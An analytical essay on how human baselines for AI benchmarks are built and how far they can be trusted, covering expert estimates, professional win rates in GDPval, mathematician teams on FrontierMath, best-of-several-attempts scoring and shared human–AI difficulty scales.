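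The 89.8% is an expert estimate, as Hendrycks and colleagues openly said. But people who quote it as "human expert performance" often don't mention that it involved guessing and used 95th-percentile scores. Candidates at that level are unusually strong, and they also differ from practising professionals. Most people who take a medical licensing exam are students or recent graduates who have spent months revising for it. An experienced surgeon might do worse on a question about a rare metabolic disease without being a worse surgeon.

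As with GPQA, the figure combines a different specialist for each subject. No one person is at the 95th percentile in law, medicine, physics and all the other subjects, so an AI that scores 85% falls short of this imaginary expert but probably knows more across the whole test than any individual.

The largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model in 2020, scored 43.9%, which was 9 points above the crowdworkers and 46 points below the estimated expert score. Both comparisons were correct, but only the second helped show whether GPT-3 could replace a professional. An estimate was enough to settle that question when the gap was 46 points, but not for later models that scored within a few points of the estimated 89.8%, because nobody knows how far off the estimate was.

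### Judging the work itself

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark from OpenAI designed to resemble professionals' actual work more closely than multiple-choice questions do. It covers 44 mainly digital occupations from the nine largest sectors of the US economy. People recruited from those occupations, including lawyers, nurses and real estate brokers, wrote 1,320 tasks based on work they had done. Each task consists of a request, often with files attached, and a finished product such as a report, a spreadsheet or a set of slides. The average task took a professional about seven hours.

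The recruits had at least 4 years of experience in their occupation and 14 on average. They also had to pass an interview, a background check and a quiz, and fewer than one applicant in ten contributed tasks to the full set. The group is much better documented than either set of GPQA experts, and it is probably a better group than an ordinary employer could hire. Patwardhan and colleagues note that median wages likely understate what such people cost.

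Other professionals in the same occupation ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work produced for the same request, one of them by a human. Each comparison took over an hour. Every AI system attempted each of 220 tasks three times, and three graders judged each attempt. The main result is the percentage of comparisons in which graders rated the AI's work better than the human's (a win) or equally good (a tie). In the original study, the best system, Claude Opus 4.1, reached 47.6%.

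AI systems have improved quickly since then. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. More recent results mostly compare AI systems with each other. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, runs its own version of the benchmark and found in September that GPT-6 Astra was about 45 Elo points below GPT-5.6 Sol. A gap of that size means Sol's work would be preferred in about 56% of direct comparisons, but it doesn't show how either model compares with a person.

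An employer would also want to know what happens when the AI's work is not good enough. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated this for a simple arrangement in which a professional lets the AI try once, checks the result and redoes the task if it is unsatisfactory. The expected time is

M + R + (1 − w)H,

where M is the AI's working time, R the time to check its work, w the AI's win rate and H the time a professional needs to do the task alone. On average, H was 404 minutes and R was 109. GPT-5 produced its work 90 times as fast as a person, but with a win rate of 39% the whole arrangement was only 1.12 times as fast. At GPT-5.5's 84.9%, if ties count as good enough and checking takes just as long, it would be about 2.3 times as fast. The formula leaves out the cost of serious mistakes. When graders looked again at tasks that GPT-5 had lost, they rated about 3% of its failures as catastrophic,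 meaning harmful or dangerously wrong.

The tasks are also more clearly specified than most professional work. Each request contains all the necessary context, and the AI has one attempt with no chance to ask questions. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their original length and left out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse. So GDPval is good evidence about well-specified office tasks, but weaker evidence about whole jobs, because professionals spend much of the day finding out what the client wants.

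### One professional and one attempt

Each comparison involves a single piece of work by one person and a grader's opinion, so a result of 84.9% could mean that the AI is better than 85% of professionals, but it could also mean something quite different.

In the original study, two professionals who judged the same pair of products agreed only 71% of the time. If we ignore ties and assume that one product in each pair really is better and that every grader is equally likely to spot it, 71% agreement implies that a grader picks the better product about 82% of the time. An AI whose work was better than the human's on every task would therefore win only about 82% of the comparisons, which is roughly what GPT-5.5 achieved.

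Suppose instead that the graders are always right and that the same 15% of professionals beat the AI every time. In an occupation with 50,000 members, 7,500 people would be consistently better than the AI. Yet the win rate is about the same as in the first case, where the AI may be better than everyone. The truth is probably somewhere in between, since graders surely agree more when one product is much better, and even excellent professionals have bad days.

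To tell these cases apart, an evaluator would need several pieces of work from each professional and would have to check whether the same people keep beating the AI. GDPval has one piece of human work per task, and its 220-task set has only five tasks per occupation. Even if a different person did each of the five tasks, the best of those people would be a poor guide to how good the best lawyer or nurse in the country is.

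Other features of the comparison could favour either side. Counting every tie in the AI's favour raises its score slightly. If two equally good professionals tied 10% of the time, each would get 55% by this measure. On the other hand, the human product came from the professionals who supplied the tasks, and they may have known things about the original job that the written request left out. Graders may also have recognised some of the AI systems, since OpenAI's models used many dashes and xAI's Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. This could have helped or hurt those systems, depending on what the graders thought of AI.

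Patwardhan and colleagues point out that a win rate has no built-in upper limit, because evaluators can later replace the human work with stronger competition. That competition could also come from people, such as the most respected practitioners in each occupation, and the win rate would then give some indication of how the AI compares with the best people. The present design can show that an AI's work is usually at least as good as a strong professional's, which is what most employers want to know.

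### Matching the expert to the question

A PhD in biology does not make someone an expert in every part of biology. Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) therefore assigned questions to human experts by specialism in *SciPredict*, which tested whether AI systems can predict the results of experiments. They built 405 questions from studies published after March 2025, too recent for the AI systems to have seen in training, and sorted them into 33 subfields of physics, chemistry and biology. The human baseline came from a separate group of experts, about three quarters of whom had doctorates.

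The experts were right about 20% of the time, and the 15 AI systems scored between 14% and 26%. Both groups were usually wrong, but at face value the best systems of early 2026 did slightly better than the experts on this task.

The matching was looser than it sounds. The list of specialisms for each subfield includes zoology under optics and under particle physics, software engineering under immunology, and "digital technologies applied to education" under catalysis. Some of these people may have had relevant experience that the list doesn't show. But the published percentages for the group's degrees, fields and countries are all consistent with a group of 39 people, barely more than one per subfield. With so few, some questions would inevitably have gone to people from neighbouring fields. The experts scored 26% in physics and 23% in biology but only 9% in chemistry, and it is hard to know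 whether chemistry experiments are less predictable or the chemists were further from their own specialisms.

Poor matching lowers the human baseline and makes the AI look better, as including non-experts did in some of the medical studies that Nagendran and colleagues reviewed. Sehwag and colleagues rightly call their baseline a reference point, not an upper bound. A six-point lead over a poorly matched group is weak evidence that an AI predicts experiments better than the people who run them.

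In SciPredict, experts and AI systems also rated how feasible it was to predict each result without doing the experiment. When the experts thought it impossible, they were right about 5% of the time, and when they thought it very feasible, about 80%. The AI systems were right about 20% of the time regardless of their rating. A laboratory could therefore act on the experts' confident predictions and run the experiment in the other cases, but it could not use the AI systems' ratings this way. Two advisers with the same average accuracy may thus differ greatly in their value to an employer. Newer models have since replaced those tested, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, so this weakness may have shrunk.

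### What a second person reveals

Many expert baselines report only an average, which hides how much the experts differ. *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) is unusual in reporting results for both people who tried each task. It covers the work of an applied scientist, someone who builds AI tools for businesses. The person or AI has to interview a simulated client to find out what the client needs, then build a working AI agent. The benchmark scores the agent from 0 to 1 on new cases.

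Two people attempted each of the seven tasks, with a soft limit of four hours. The table compares them with Claude Opus 4.8, whose score is the average of three successful attempts.

| Task | Better person | Other person | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking invoices | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.72 |
| Summarising customer calls | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| Reviewing contracts | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| Making slides | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.70 |
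| Airline bookings | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Answering sales and service questions | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| Bank customer support | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The better person beat the AI on six of the seven tasks, and the AI beat the other person on four and drew on one. On three tasks, the AI's score lies between the two people's, so if Srivastava and colleagues had tested only one person per task, whether the AI looked better or worse than a professional on those three would have depended on chance. Two people are still far too few to show how the AI compares with applied scientists in general. By the formula for small samples, an AI that beat both of two randomly chosen people could still be worse than as many as 78% of the profession.

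The participants could use Claude Code, an AI programming assistant, running the same Claude Opus 4.8 that they were competing against, so their scores don't measure what people can do unaided. This may be the more useful comparison for an employer, because a newly hired applied scientist would also have such an assistant, and the choice is between the AI alone and a person who uses it. The participants did add something, since they uncovered 83% of the client's requirements on average, compared with 65% for Claude Opus 5, the best AI at this part of the job.

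Claude Opus 5, a newer model, also did better overall. In one of the two main set-ups it beat the better person on three tasks, drew on one and lost on three. A single generation of models can overtake a baseline of two people, and after that the baseline can't be used to estimate how many professionals are still ahead.

### Is "expert" too broad a group?

Critics of professional baselines can argue that "expert-level" is unclear, because one qualified person scored 0.66 and another 0.43 on the same contracts in AppSci-Bench. A licence shows that someone once met a minimum standard, but not how far above it they are now. Two lawyers with 14 years of experience each may differ more from each other than either does from a law student. On this view, saying that an AI matches "experts" is almost as vague as saying that it matches "humans".

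But employers hire from the same wide range of ability. A hospital patient sees the doctor on duty, who is seldom the best in the country, and a small firm hires whichever accountant applies and seems competent. If an AI does the work as well as the typical qualified applicant, the firm has good reason to consider using it, even if some accountants are much better. If the firm insisted that the AI match the best accountant, it could reject a tool that is better than anyone it could hire.

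The reply is convincing for the average case if the baseline represents the people an employer could hire. GDPval's professionals were probably better than that, and SciPredict's may have been worse on some of their questions. The reply also depends on evaluators reporting the whole range of human scores along with the average. A hospital may care most about whether the AI is ever worse than its weakest radiologist, which an average can't show.

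Comparing AI with qualified professionals is much less convincing when people seek out a particular expert instead of taking whoever is available. A company facing a lawsuit that could bankrupt it will pay several times the usual fee for a particular lawyer, and a patient with a rare tumour may cross a continent to see one surgeon. In these cases, the person who would otherwise do the work is one of the best in the field, so an AI that matches the typical professional would be worse.

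## The case for comparing AI with the best people, singly or together

In ordinary speech, "superhuman" means better than any human. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) uses this standard when it defines superintelligence as intelligence that far surpasses "even the smartest human in every domain". People applied the same standard to chess. By the early 1990s computers could beat almost every player, but hardly anyone considered the contest over until Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997.

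A more practical reason is that many important scientific results come from a few researchers, or from teams whose members know different things. An AI that matches the typical scientist could produce a lot of ordinary research but none of those results. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* describes a possible route to superintelligence in which developers run many copies of an AI that can do research as well as any human, and divide the work of building a better AI among the copies. If the AI were only as good as the average researcher, all the copies might get stuck where average researchers do.

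It is harder to decide who the best people are and how to combine their results, and those choices can nearly double a human baseline.

### Four ways to score the best people

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe try the same six problems. Ana solves problems 1, 2 and 3, Ben solves 1, 2 and 4, Chloe solves 1 and 5, and nobody solves 6. On average, they solve 44% of the problems.

| Standard | Problems that count as solved | Score |
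|---|---|---|
| Best individual | 1, 2 and 3 (Ana) or 1, 2 and 4 (Ben) | 50% |
| Committee score, by majority vote | 1 and 2 | 33% |
| Union score | 1 to 5 | 83% |

The fourth standard, the best attempt on each task, gives the same result as the union when people either solve a problem or don't, but it differs when tasks have graded scores. Suppose Chloe scores 40 on one task and 90 on another, and Ana scores 70 and 20. The best individual is Chloe, with an average of 65. The best attempts are Ana's 70 and Chloe's 90, which average 80, higher than either person's own average.

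A committee score is a group's combined result. In the example, it is lower than the best individual's score because, on each of problems 3, 4 and 5, the majority outvotes the one person who solved it. A committee whose members talk to each other could do much better, since someone who has found a proof can usually convince the others.

Voting and averaging work better in forecasting, where everyone is partly right. Suppose two people put the chance of an event at 60% and 100%, and it happens. The Brier score, a common measure of forecasting error, is the square of the distance between the forecast and the outcome, so they score 0.16 and 0, an average of 0.08. Their average forecast, 80%, scores 0.04, which is better than their average score but worse than the second person's 0.

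Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, explain that recent studies call an AI "superforecaster-level" if it matches the pooled forecasts of superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events. In a test from summer 2024, the pooled superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.096 (lower is better) and the pooled general public 0.121. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model at the time, scored 0.122, behind the pooled superforecasters and about level with the pooled public. Lee and colleagues think such models had probably already passed the average individual.

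### Forty mathematicians and 23 problems

In 2025, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, ran a competition that shows how much the choice of human standard can matter. It had built FrontierMath, a benchmark of 300 mathematics problems ranging from upper-undergraduate level to problems that challenge even Fields Medal winners. To get a human baseline, it invited about forty people to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Roughly half were undergraduates with very strong competition records, and the rest were specialists who had, or were working towards, a graduate degree in their field.

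The participants formed eight teams of four or five, and each team had 4.5 hours to solve 23 problems. They could search the internet and write code, but they could not use generative AI or contact anyone outside the team. Seven of the problems were accessible to a clever undergraduate. The other 16 were advanced problems in topology, algebraic geometry, combinatorics and number theory, which Epoch AI chose to suit the specialists taking part. The top three teams won $1,000, $800 and $400, and everyone else received $150.

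| | Problems solved, out of 23 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Average team | 4.4 | 19% |
| o4-mini-medium | 5 | 22% |
| Best team | 6 | 26% |
| Union of the eight teams | 8 | 35% |

OpenAI's o4-mini-medium, one of the two best AI systems on these problems at the time, solved half a problem more than the average team, one fewer than the best team, and three fewer than the number solved by at least one of the eight teams. With only 23 problems, the first two gaps are too small to mean much, and Epoch AI considers the model roughly on par with the teams. The model solved no problem that all eight teams had failed to solve.

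These teams were strong, but they weren't the strongest possible. None had specialists in all four advanced areas, so the average team probably did worse than one that did. The scoring rules may also have lowered the percentages, because they gave teams that wanted the prize a reason to spend time on hard problems when they could have solved easier ones. An advanced problem earned two points and a general one earned one, with an extra point for each area in which a team solved something.

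The teams also had little time. A team of five had 22.5 person-hours in total, or less than one per problem. Epoch AI expects that people would have done substantially better with more time.

### Eight teams and eight attempts

The union of eight teams amounts to eight attempts at each problem, whereas o4-mini-medium had only one. Epoch AI considers the union too generous for this reason, and the average too harsh because of the missing specialists. It estimates human performance on the 23 problems at about 20–30%, between the two.

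The eight attempts could have mattered much more than they did. If every team had a 19% chance of solving any given problem, independently of the others, at least one team would be expected to solve

1 − (1 − 0.19)^8 = 81%

of them. The actual union was 35%. The eight teams produced about 35 correct solutions between them, but to only eight different problems, so on average more than four teams solved each of those eight. Most of the difference was between problems that several teams could do and problems that none could, with much less left over for luck.

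AI scores also rise when results from several runs or systems are combined. On Tier 4, FrontierMath's separate set of research-level problems, GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 in each of two runs but eight different problems across the two, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research problems mathematicians have already solved, gave five AI systems ten such problems in October. GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven for $36. ProofCouncil, which runs the same model with much more computation, solved nine for $1,888. Counted together, the five systems solved all ten.

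A union of people is a sensible standard for testing whether anyone can still do something that machines cannot. But then the machines' results should be combined too, as in a fair comparison with the ARC-AGI-2 panel. Adding more teams can raise a union score but never lower it, so there is no natural point to stop adding them. The score therefore depends on how many people were tested as well as their ability, and it means little without that number.

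### From 23 problems to the whole benchmark

The competition had a larger share of very hard problems than FrontierMath as a whole. Tier 3, the research-level part of the main benchmark, made up 70% of the competition's problems but only 40% of the full set. Tier 1, at undergraduate level, made up 17% of the competition and 20% of the full set, and Tier 2, at graduate level, made up 13% and 40%. To estimate how people would do on the full benchmark, Epoch AI calculated their scores for each tier and weighted them by the tier's share of the full set. This raised the average team's score from 19% to about 30%, and the score for the union of the teams' correct answers from 35% to 52%.

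Epoch AI doubts that this adjustment is reliable. The same calculation would give o4-mini-medium about 37% on the full benchmark, but it scored 19%. The gap may exist because the competition's Tier 1 and Tier 2 problems were easier than usual for those tiers.

Such a distortion is serious because there are so few problems. Only three came from Tier 2, and together they determine 40% of the reweighted score. Each is worth about 13 percentage points, while a research-level Tier 3 problem is worth 2.5. A single Tier 2 problem that happened to be easy could therefore shift the result more than five Tier 3 problems combined.

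If the reweighting inflated the human scores by the same proportion as the model's, the corrected figures would be about 15% for the average team and 27% for the union. This is a rough guess, because people and AI may not find the same problems easy. Epoch AI still regards 30–50% as the most informative range for the human baseline. But Epoch AI also picked problems that suited the participants' knowledge, while the full benchmark covers many fields that no single mathematician knows well. The lower figures may therefore be closer to what these teams would have scored on the full benchmark.

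### When the choice of standard matters

In 2025, Epoch AI expected AI to clearly pass the 30–50% range by the end of the year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the best score at the end of the year was 40.7%, in the middle of that range. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports a score of 94% by September 2026.

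| Date | Best AI score on FrontierMath | Above the average team (about 30%)? | Above the union (about 52%)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the 2025 forecasts | 2%, then 24% with OpenAI's o3 | No | No |
| End of 2025 | 40.7% | Yes | No |
| September 2026 | 94% | Yes | Yes |

The choice between these two standards changed the verdict only while the AI's score lay between them. In 2024 people were ahead by both standards, and today the AI is. At the end of 2025 the AI's score was 40.7%, which is above 27% and below 52%. The verdict then depended on whether the AI was compared with the union or the average team and, if with the union, on whether the results were reweighted.

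However, the 94% and the teams' scores come from different versions of the benchmark. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that a review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) describes Epoch AI's June revision, which corrected 123 of the 300 problems in the first three tiers and removed five. The teams worked on the early-2025 version, where a team could give the right answer to a faulty problem and get no credit.

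Faulty problems are unlikely to explain a gap this large. If a third of the competition's 23 problems were unsound and the teams solved only sound ones, their union would be eight out of about 15, or 53%. The same correction would raise the reweighted union from 52% to 78%, still well below 94%. On Tier 4, which the teams did not attempt, OpenAI reports 98% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to some of the problems and solutions, which is a reason for caution about its own models' scores.

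AI has overtaken these eight teams, singly and together, under competition conditions. The result does not extend to the whole profession with unlimited time. According to Epoch AI, a typical problem takes a specialist in the right branch several hours, and the hardest take days. Mathematicians also wrote the problems and their solutions, so a union that included those mathematicians would score close to 100% on a corrected set, and no AI could beat it by much.

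### Problems that nobody had solved

Open problems remove that limit. If mathematicians have worked on a problem for decades without solving it, an AI that solves it has done better on that problem than everyone who tried.

Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, turn this into a benchmark. From a list of 652 questions associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, they chose 68 for their interest and difficulty. All 68 were still open in August 2026. An AI has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a program that checks proofs, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and four other AI systems solved none. According to Epoch AI, 17 of the 68 had been solved by late October, counting solutions by anyone, with or without AI.

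The human union score on this list started at zero only because the list was limited to problems that no one had solved. A score of 3% therefore shows that an AI can solve a few problems that no mathematician had solved, but not that it is better than all mathematicians at mathematics in general. The significance of the score also depends on how hard people had tried, because many of the best mathematicians have worked on some open problems without success, while other problems have attracted little attention.

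Solving a famous problem is much stronger evidence. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years, and that it had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October. Each Millennium problem has carried a million-dollar prize since 2000, so a lack of effort can hardly explain why they stayed open. If AI really has solved an open problem, it has met the strictest standard on that problem. But Adamczewski and Bloom point out that solutions are announced without a record of the failures, so we can't tell from them how often an AI succeeds when it tries.

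### The best attempt at each research task

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests skill in AI research and uses the best attempt on each task as a baseline. It is meant to measure experimental taste, the skill of designing experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them. Its eight tasks include choosing the data on which to train a language model. The person or AI under test describes an experiment, a separate AI programmer carries it out, and the results inform the next experiment. The programmer is the same for everyone, so the test does not reward skill at coding. Each run has 40 hours on one H100, a processor widely used for AI research.

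The 24 experts had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Before starting, each was paid to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the relevant field and writing a short review. At least two experts attempted each task, and three did on average. Jaffe and Sherburn used the best result on each task as its baseline. They ran each AI six times per task and averaged the results.

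The main measure is how much computing time an AI needs to match a human result. An AI that reaches the best expert's final score in 20 hours, when the expert needed 40, has a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its lead in final quality was smaller. It improved on a deliberately weak starting solution by 14% more than the best expert did. GPT-6 Astra's multiplier was 1.6, but its interval ran from 0.77 to 3.02, so it may have been slower than the experts.

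This baseline is demanding because an AI's average has to beat the best of several human attempts. But three experts per task are very unlikely to include the best researcher in the field, which makes the baseline easier to beat. Even if an AI beat all three on a task, as many as 63% of comparable experts could still be better than it, according to the formula for small samples.

The tasks also leave out some of what makes the best scientists valuable. Jaffe and Sherburn supplied the problems, so nobody had to decide what was worth studying. When they classified the solutions that people and AI systems submitted, they found none with a component new to the literature. They also withheld the scoring rule on four tasks, which is closer to real research. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop, and the experts never tried this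 version.

### How much of the best attempt is luck?

Taking the best of several attempts raises a baseline even when nobody is better than anyone else. Suppose that two equally able researchers attempt a task, and that luck makes their scores vary around the same mean with a standard deviation of σ. The better score is always the average of the two plus half the gap between them. If luck follows a normal curve, the average gap is 2σ/√π, or about 1.13σ, so the better score is on average

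σ/√π ≈ 0.56σ

above the mean. If both researchers would average 100 points in the long run and σ is 10, the better of their two attempts averages 105.6. With three researchers, as in a typical TasteVal task, it averages 108.5. If the winner tried again, the expected score would be 100.

Real experts differ in ability, so part of the winner's lead is usually genuine. If researchers' long-run averages vary around 100 with a standard deviation of 10, and luck has the same standard deviation, the better of two scores averages about 108. But the person who achieved it has a long-run average of only about 104, so half of the lead would disappear on a second attempt.

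Jaffe and Sherburn found large differences between the experts' results. But each of the 24 experts made only one attempt, so it is impossible to tell how much of the spread was due to ability. Evaluators could find out by having the same people do several similar tasks, but each attempt by an expert cost $9,123 on average.

Because luck raised the human baseline, the multiplier of 2.3 probably understates Opus 5.5's lead over what these experts could repeat. If the AI had also been scored on the best of its six runs, luck alone would have added about 1.27 standard deviations of its run-to-run variation, more than the 0.85 gained by taking the best of three equally able people. Averaging both sides would be fairer for comparing skill. A laboratory that only wants the best solution might reasonably compare the best attempts it can afford. For the price of one expert's run, it could run Opus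 5.5 about 32 times at $282 each.

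## The case for a shared scale in place of a comparison group

Nobody can convert an AI's percentile among typical adults into a win rate against lawyers, or either figure into a count of the problems that eight teams of mathematicians solved. Each figure is also tied to one benchmark, so it loses most of its value when AI systems master that benchmark and evaluators move on to a harder one. Supporters of a fourth view conclude that any single comparison group is arbitrary, and they want to place people and AI systems on one scale of difficulty or capability. An evaluator could then see where a schoolchild, a surgeon and a language model each fall.

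Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) make the case in detail in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*. The average human score on a benchmark depends on how hard the questions are and on who answered them, and the average alone doesn't separate the two. An average of 60% could come from ordinary people on easy questions or from specialists on hard ones. They point to the metre, which began as an agreed fraction of the distance from the North Pole to the equator. The choice of reference mattered less than having one that people could measure anything against.

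The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has developed a trial set of AI Capability Indicators that link AI's capabilities to human abilities, so that policymakers can judge what role AI might play in education and work.

A shared scale could replace the vague word "expert" with a number in claims about the best people. An evaluator could report that an AI solves tasks that only one person in 100,000 can solve, and readers would not have to argue about who counts as an expert.

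### From school tests to the world population

Romero and colleagues start with questions that people have already answered, and record the share who got each one right. They use only questions that need no pictures, from five sources:

- PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds in reading, mathematics and science.
- TIMSS, an international test of mathematics and science for children of about 9 and 13.
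- ICAR, a free set of reasoning tests. Nearly 97,000 people took it in the original study, with an average age of 26 and about three quarters of them in the United States.
- UK Biobank, a British health study in which 168,415 adults had two minutes to answer 13 reasoning questions.
- ReliabilityBench, a set of 401 questions that 189 people in Britain and the United States answered.

Next, a language model rates how much each question requires each of 18 abilities and kinds of knowledge, such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and knowledge of the natural sciences. The ratings run from level 0 to level 5 or more and follow written rules from *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou et al.).

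The third step extends the result from the people who took the test to everyone alive. In one PISA question, for example, pupils had to work out a man's walking speed from a formula that links the length of his steps to the number he takes per minute. Of the pupils tested, 19% got it right. The researchers describe these pupils to a language model, show it the question and the 19%, and ask how likely a person chosen at random from the whole world would be to answer correctly. The language model has to allow for age, schooling, forgetting, health and language.

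The answer is p, the estimated share of the world population that would succeed. The question's level is then

L = −log_B(p),

where B, the base, is the number of times rarer success becomes with each extra level. If B is 10 and one person in 1,000 would succeed, p is 10^(−3) and the question is at level 3. A question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, and one that only one in 100,000 can answer is at level 5. In a world of eight billion people, about 80,000 could still answer a level-5 question. A question that only one living person could answer would be at level 9.9.

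The world population is an unusual comparison group because it includes babies and people whose minds are failing with age. Romero and colleagues acknowledge that this standard may be easier for an AI to meet than one based on healthy, educated adults, the group Google DeepMind's percentile profiles would use. They argue that the world population only sets the scale's units. Once the scale exists, anyone can place schoolchildren, surgeons or AI systems on it and compare them directly.

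### Checking the extrapolation

The researchers tested the third step on cases where they knew the answer. They gave five language models the success rate of one part of a sample, such as the younger participants or those from one country, and asked for the whole sample's success rate.

| Test | Average error of the five language models | Average error with no adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| ICAR | 3.0 to 4.3 percentage points | 6.8 points |
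| PISA | 8.7 to 11.2 points | not reported |
| TIMSS | 12.1 to 16.4 points | 12.9 points |

The last column shows the result of making no adjustment, which means assuming that the whole sample would do as well as the part. On ICAR, the language models clearly improved on this. On TIMSS, three of the five did worse, and the other two did better by less than a point.

The TIMSS errors also differed between groups of countries. In a group that included the United States, England and Australia, the predictions correlated with the true rates at about 0.59. In another group, which included Singapore, Korea, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia, the correlation was about 0.02, so the predictions gave almost no indication of which questions were harder. Romero and colleagues see this as a useful measure of cultural distance. But an estimate for the whole world also has to work outside the English-speaking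 countries, where most people live.

Extrapolating to the world is also harder than this check because each part belonged to the sample that the language models had to predict, whereas hardly anyone in the world has taken any of these tests. When the models estimated world success rates for ICAR, the average gap in the published results ranged from 17 points for one model to 34 for another. Nobody has measured the world's success rate, so these gaps are presumably distances from the success rates of the people who took the test, and a large gap need not be a mistake. But the two models' estimates must differ by at least 17 points on average, and without a measurement we can't tell which is closer to the truth.

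### How far up do the data reach?

An error of three percentage points hardly matters when half the population can answer a question, but it matters a great deal when very few people can. If one person in 1,000 can solve a problem and a language model overestimates that share by three percentage points, its estimate is 3.1%, which moves the problem from level 3 to level 1.5.

Few of the questions could provide direct evidence about rare abilities. The ICAR and UK Biobank questions are multiple-choice, and guessing alone keeps a question with four options at or below level 0.6 unless a wrong option is especially tempting. PISA and TIMSS test children on material that many of them have learned at school. On ReliabilityBench, even if all 189 people had tried the same question and only one had answered it correctly, it would have been at only level 2.3. An evaluator would need 300,000 people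 to try a level-5 question to expect just three correct answers. The upper levels therefore depend mostly on the judgement of language models.

The calibration of B has the same weakness. For each ability, Romero and colleagues took the questions that demanded it at least as much as any other ability and averaged their estimated difficulty at each rated level. They then fitted a straight line through these averages. A slope of m gives a base of 10^m. The last column of the table shows R², the share of the variation in the averages that the line accounts for.

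| Ability or demand | Base B | How many times rarer success is at level 5 than at level 1 | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume (how long the task takes) | 32 | 1,000,000 | 0.65 |
| Attention and scanning | 17 | 87,000 | 0.86 |
| Metacognition | 6.7 | 2,000 | 0.64 |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | 670 | 0.77 |
| Conceptualisation and learning | 3.2 | 100 | 0.98 |
| Atypicality (how unusual the task is) | 3.0 | 80 | 0.12 |
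| Quantitative reasoning | 1.7 | 9 | 0.57 |
| Comprehension | 1.6 | 7 | 0.43 |
| Spatial reasoning | 1.3 | 2.5 | 0.67 |

If the ratings had fitted the intended base of 10, every figure in the third column would be 10,000. The calibration shows that level 4 in one ability is not equivalent to level 4 in another, so an AI's uncorrected ratings on different abilities are not directly comparable. But each line has at most five points, and hard questions were scarce. The slope for social cognition was negative, which would mean that people found harder questions easier. This probably happened because there were too few examples at levels 3 and 4. No question in the five sources had a million test-takers, so nobody can have observed the millionfold difference for volume.

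Romero and colleagues describe the work as a first step, and it is promising for ordinary abilities. It could eventually give a rough estimate of human performance on benchmarks that no person has taken. It can't yet place the best people on the scale, because almost none of its data come from tasks that only they can do.

### People entered as if they were models

Epoch AI's capability scale takes a different route and starts from AI systems' own scores. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give each AI system a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D. They then look for the values that best reproduce the known scores under the formula

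score = σ(α(C − D)).

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0% to 100%, and α sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A system whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If α is 1, a system one unit above that difficulty scores 73%, and a system two units above it scores 88%. The method can compare two systems that never took the same test, as long as other systems' scores connect the tests. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 AI systems on 38 benchmarks. They estimated GPT-5's capability at 2.65 and found that the best systems were gaining about 0.55 units a year.

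A capability of 2.65 means little to anyone who doesn't already know the systems. In March 2026, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* added human reference points. The lab entered groups of people in the data as if they were AI systems, with scores from published human baselines, and used the same formula to place them on the scale. It also removed eight benchmarks, most of them easy for people and hard for AI, and moved the zero point, so its units differ from those of the original scale. On the lab's version, GPT-5 is at 2.81.

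| Group | Capability | Human scores in the lab's list |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | MMLU 34.5%, ScienceQA 88.4%, TriviaQA 79.7% |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | GPQA Diamond 21.9%, GSM8K 96.8%, MATH Level 5 40%, OSWorld 72.4% |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | GPQA Diamond 81.2% and 69.7%, MMLU 89.8% |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | FrontierMath 35%, PRBench Finance 79.6% |
| Top performer | 4.53 | GeoBench 90%, MATH Level 5 90% |

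The order looks right, but it rests on very few scores, and some are not what their labels suggest. The skilled generalist's 40% on MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, comes from one computer science PhD student who, according to the lab's later list, "does not especially like mathematics". One of the three domain-expert scores is an estimate that MMLU's creators made without testing experts. The committee's 35% on FrontierMath is the share of problems solved by at least one of Epoch AI's eight teams, which never worked together as a committee. Its 79.6% on PRBench Finance is the rate at which experts agreed with one another, not a score on the tasks.

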